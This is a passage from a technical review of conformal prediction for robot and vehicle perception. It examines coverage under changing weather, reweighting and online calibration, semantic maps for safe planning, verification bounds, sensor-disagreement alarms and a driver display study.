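Abstention did not reliably compensate for lost coverage. On ModelNet40 in fog, the abstention rate rose to 37.5% at the fourth level, then dropped to 24.5% at the fifth, where coverage was lowest. The 24.5% could be a copying error, since snow has the same value. A planner would also need the coverage of the predictions the system keeps, which Kumar and colleagues do not report separately.

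In *Conformal Prediction for Reliable Test-Time Uncertainty in Robotic Vision*, Liu and Mohanty tested two open-vocabulary models, which look for whatever classes a user names in text. On the driving dataset KITTI, with a 90% coverage target, the segmentation model CLIPSeg reached 89.8% and the detector Grounding DINO 67.2%.

In the segmentation figure, a pixel counts as covered if the entropy of its class probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, is below the threshold. This is not coverage in the usual sense because it ignores the true label. A model that confidently labelled every road pixel "sky" could also reach 90%.

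The detection score uses the true label, since it is one minus the confidence of the best box that has the right class and overlaps the object enough. Liu and Mohanty attribute the low coverage to the combined difficulty of locating and classifying objects. But difficulty alone should make conformal sets larger, not reduce their coverage.

The results at other targets suggest a different cause. Coverage was 60.1%, 67.2% and 70.4% for targets of 80%, 90% and 95%, about three quarters of the target each time. This would be expected if the detector found only three quarters of the objects and the calibration ignored the rest. In that case, as with the missed railway signals, raising the target could not make up for the missed objects.

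Liu and Mohanty also tested both models in adverse weather. They report that averaging predictions over rotated and flipped copies of an image gave the most stable segmentation thresholds, but they give no separate coverage figures for adverse weather. They repeated the same protocol for these tests. If that included recalibration, the results would not show how a threshold set in fair weather performs in bad weather.

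### Reweighting the calibration data

If developers know how conditions have changed, they can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new ones. Each example x gets the weight

w(x) = frequency of x in operation / frequency of x in the calibration data

The threshold is the smallest score such that the examples scoring at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the total weight. The total includes the weight of the new example, whose score is unknown.

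In the earlier four-class example, 80% of the boxes came from daytime, and the threshold of 0.70 covered 96% by day and 70% by night. If the car now drives half its time at night, average coverage falls to 83%. To match the new conditions, daytime boxes are weighted by 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and night-time boxes by 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. With these weights and a very large calibration set, the threshold rises to 0.80, the night-time sets grow from two labels to three, and average coverage rises to 93%.

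The repair works only if the calibration set includes data from the new conditions. If it has no night-time boxes, no finite weight can represent them. The relation between image and label must also stay the same, and it changes if annotators in a second city apply the label "medium vehicle" to different types of van.

Unequal weights also make the threshold less stable. A common estimate of the effective number of examples is (Σw)² / Σw². With 800 daytime and 200 night-time boxes, the weights above reduce 1,000 examples to the equivalent of 640. For whole images, developers would have to estimate the weights, for instance with a classifier that distinguishes old images from new ones. Errors in those estimates affect coverage.

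### Adjusting α during operation

The other repair needs no knowledge of how conditions have changed. Angelopoulos and colleagues devote a chapter of their textbook to such online methods, including methods for sequences that an adversary chooses. A simple version adjusts the working miscoverage level α_t after each prediction:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the set missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the adjustment. A miss lowers α_t, which makes the next set larger. A success raises it slightly. Adding up the adjustments over T predictions gives

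average miss rate = α + (α_1 − α_(T+1)) / (γT)

If α_t falls below zero, the system returns every label and can't miss, so α_t never drops below −γ. With α = α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, the average miss rate after 1,000 frames is therefore at most 11.1%, however the weather changes.

This guarantee covers the long-run average, so misses can still come in bursts. If 500 easy frames in a row raise α_t from 0.1 to 0.6, the system can then miss the next 67 frames before α_t falls below zero. That is more than five seconds at ROAD's 12 frames per second.

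The method also needs the true label soon after each prediction. A car can check a predicted position against a later measurement, but it receives no label showing whether a distant figure was a pedestrian or a cyclist. For joint coverage, err_t must be 1 whenever any task's prediction set misses the true value. Adjusting each task separately controls only each task's own average error rate.

### A semantic map for a planner

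In *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps*, Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues (2026) let a user choose the fraction of missions a robot should complete. The robot has to reach a goal while staying at least 4 metres from people, 2 metres from trucks, 1 metre from cars and half a metre from trees. As it drives, it builds a grid map with a prediction set of labels for each cell, and it assumes each cell contains the most dangerous object in its set. If it finds no safe path, it explores to shrink the sets.

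The safety claim holds only if every mapped cell's prediction set contains the true label at every time step. Guaranteeing coverage for each cell separately would be far too weak. The simulated area measures 70 by 25 metres, or 1,750 cells of one square metre. If each cell had 99.9% coverage and the misses were independent, all the sets would contain their true labels only about 17% of the time, even at a single time step.

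Sundarsingh and colleagues therefore give each calibration environment one score, the worst error over all cells, time steps and paths the robot might take. Including every path avoids the circular problem with planners, because the guarantee holds whichever path the robot takes. In practice they checked only ten random paths per environment, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

They calibrated on 50 simulated environments and tested on 61, with these results at a 90% target:

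| Labels the planner uses | All cells covered | Missions completed | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal sets | 90% | 97% | 71.7 m |
| Sets whose uncalibrated probabilities total 90% | 42% | 77% | 66.1 m |
| Most likely label only | 10% | 66% | 48.9 m |
| Conformal sets, changed scenes | 80% | 93% | – |

Most failures of the two comparison planners involved partly hidden objects, such as a person standing among trees whom the map labelled "tree". The conformal set for that map cell also contained the label for a person, so the robot using the set kept its distance, which made its paths longer.

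Missions succeeded more often than maps were right because many mistakes didn't affect the route. Requiring coverage of the whole map is sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. The developers can't easily relax this requirement because they don't know in advance which cells the robot will pass through.

The changed scenes had dawn or dusk lighting and one to ten randomly placed trees instead of nine in fixed rows. The sets covered the whole map in 49 of 61 environments. If true coverage were still 90%, a count this low would occur less than 2% of the time. The tree layout mattered more than the light. Missions still succeeded more than 90% of the time, though no theorem guaranteed that rate.

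The proof also assumes a sensor that sees in all directions and detects every object within range. An object that returns no reading looks like free space, and conformal prediction on the map can't correct this. The simulated robot had only a forward-facing camera, but Sundarsingh and colleagues saw no failures caused by its limited view.

A small real robot also drove with the thresholds from the simulation. Its path lengthened from 24.4 metres at a 90% target to 25.8 metres at 99%. This demonstration provides no success rate. Also, 50 calibration environments are too few for a 99% guarantee unless every cell's prediction set includes every label.

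### Error bounds for a verifier

A verifier checks a system before it drives by computing every state the system could reach and testing whether any is unsafe. This computation requires a limit on the perception error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses a limit that depends on where the vehicle is.

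For a racing car in a corridor, most of the lidar error occurs near the corner. Geng and colleagues divide the track into regions and record the largest error in each region on every calibration run. They set a separate bound for each region, with miscoverage levels that add up to 5%. By the union bound, there is at least a 95% probability that every error along a new run stays within the bound for its region.

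Here coverage must hold jointly over all time steps, not just at each one separately, because a single large error can send the car onto a course that the verification didn't cover. A Bonferroni split over 90 steps would need at least 1,799 calibration runs for a finite bound, compared with 139 for a split over seven regions.

Two tests compared the regional method with one whose bounds vary over time instead. The first used Mountain Car, a standard simulation in which a weak car must gain momentum to climb a hill. The best regional version reduced the total size of the reachable sets by 21%, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48. The second used a model of a one-tenth-scale racing car. The sets were almost the same size (2.456 against 2.469 square metres), and the verified distance to the nearest wall was about one centimetre greater, at roughly 21 centimetres.

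Measured coverage was about 95% for Mountain Car and 97% for the racing car. Geng and colleagues blurred the Mountain Car images to simulate a distribution shift from the network's training data, but the calibration runs had the same blur, so the thresholds already accounted for it. The guarantee also requires an accurate model of the car's motion, and the model for the racing car assumes no slipping.

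Neither study predicted agent, location and action for the same road user. A planner at a junction might yield only if an object is a pedestrian, is in its lane and is crossing. The prediction sets for agent, location and action must all contain the true label for every nearby road user, in every frame until the manoeuvre ends. With five road users and two seconds of video at 12 frames per second, that is 360 sets. For 95% joint coverage, a Bonferroni correction that divides the 5% error rate equally among the sets would need at least 7,199 calibration manoeuvres. Using the worst score across all the sets in each manoeuvre would need only 19, but could produce very large sets.

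If the planner accounts for every combination in the product set, forbidden combinations make it brake for situations that can't occur, but they don't make it unsafe. Filtering them out with correct rules would reduce that braking.

### Disagreement between sensors as an alarm

*Safety Assurance for Autonomous Systems with Multiple Sensor Modalities*, by Balakrishnan, Bernard and colleagues, treats disagreement between sensors as a warning in a simulated factory. Workers wear radio tags that track their positions, and a camera system estimates the same positions independently. The sensors count as consistent if their estimates stay within 5 centimetres of each other for half a second.

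When they disagree, the controller starts from the worker's last consistent position and assumes the worker may have moved at top speed in any direction. It stops any robot whose virtual fence the worker could have crossed.

Balakrishnan and colleagues calibrated on 1,000 simulated runs of 60 seconds, each with five workers and five robots. They conclude that, with at least 95% probability, consistent sensors imply a position error of at most 0.8 metres. Even if that probability applies to a whole run, it would allow an average of three failed runs an hour.

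The alarm resembles the contradiction check for tasks linked by rules, but it uses geometry instead of rules. If both estimates are within 0.8 metres of the truth, they can't be more than 1.6 metres apart, so a larger gap means at least one is more than 0.8 metres off. Estimates 10 centimetres apart can both be within 0.8 metres of the truth, so the strict 5-centimetre limit will also raise false alarms.

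The guarantee is an if-then statement that is automatically true whenever the sensors disagree. A monitor that always reported disagreement would satisfy it but keep stopping the robots. Balakrishnan and colleagues do not report how often the sensors agreed. Their simulation also gave the radio tags separate random errors, so the two systems were unlikely to be wrong in the same way. In a real factory, an error in a shared coordinate system could shift both estimates equally without triggering the alarm.

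### Prediction sets for drivers

A driver can't read a list of six possible labels at speed, so AR-CP, the driver-assistance project by Doula and colleagues, displays the prediction set's nearest common parent class on the windscreen.

On ROAD's agent task, with one minus softmax as the score and a 90% coverage target, showing each set's nearest common parent class replaced an average of 6.03 labels with one, at a reported coverage of 89%. This display rule always gives one label because any set has one nearest common parent. The parent class keeps the set's coverage by being less specific.

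The six-label sets were also a weak baseline. With the same detector, RAPS produced sets averaging 1.22 labels with 97% coverage. At a target of only 50%, its sets averaged 1.01 labels and still had 94% coverage, which suggests that the top label alone was right about 94% of the time. For most objects, a driver would have learned more from that label than from a broad category.

AR-CP highlights only objects whose prediction sets exceed a chosen size, to avoid distracting the driver. The 90% guarantee is an average over all objects, so it does not apply separately to the uncertain ones AR-CP highlights.

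Doula and colleagues tested the display with 15 licensed drivers aged 18 to 34, who used a virtual-reality headset and a steering wheel. The four scenes came from ROAD and two other datasets of difficult conditions. Participants drove without assistance, with a box and the full prediction set, and with the parent class. Doula and colleagues conclude that AR-CP supports safer driving, with low mental load and high situational awareness.

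This is early evidence about how a display affects people. The study tested fifteen young participants in a simulator, so it can't show whether the display prevents crashes. None of the three conditions displayed the detector's single best label, so the study also can't separate the benefit of showing the parent class from the benefit of highlighting an object at all.

### Vehicles in service

None of these studies reports coverage from vehicles in regular service. The closest test is Sundarsingh and colleagues' short drive with a small robot. Geng and colleagues cite news reports about a Cruise robotaxi's crash with a pedestrian and Waymo's recall of 672 vehicles after a collision with a utility pole as reasons for verification, not as tests of conformal prediction.

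A useful fleet record would contain the prediction sets for all tasks, the planner's decision and the true labels. People would have to add the labels later, for a random sample of drives. If they labelled only crashes and alarms, the record would omit most cases in which the sets were wrong but consistent with each other and nothing happened.
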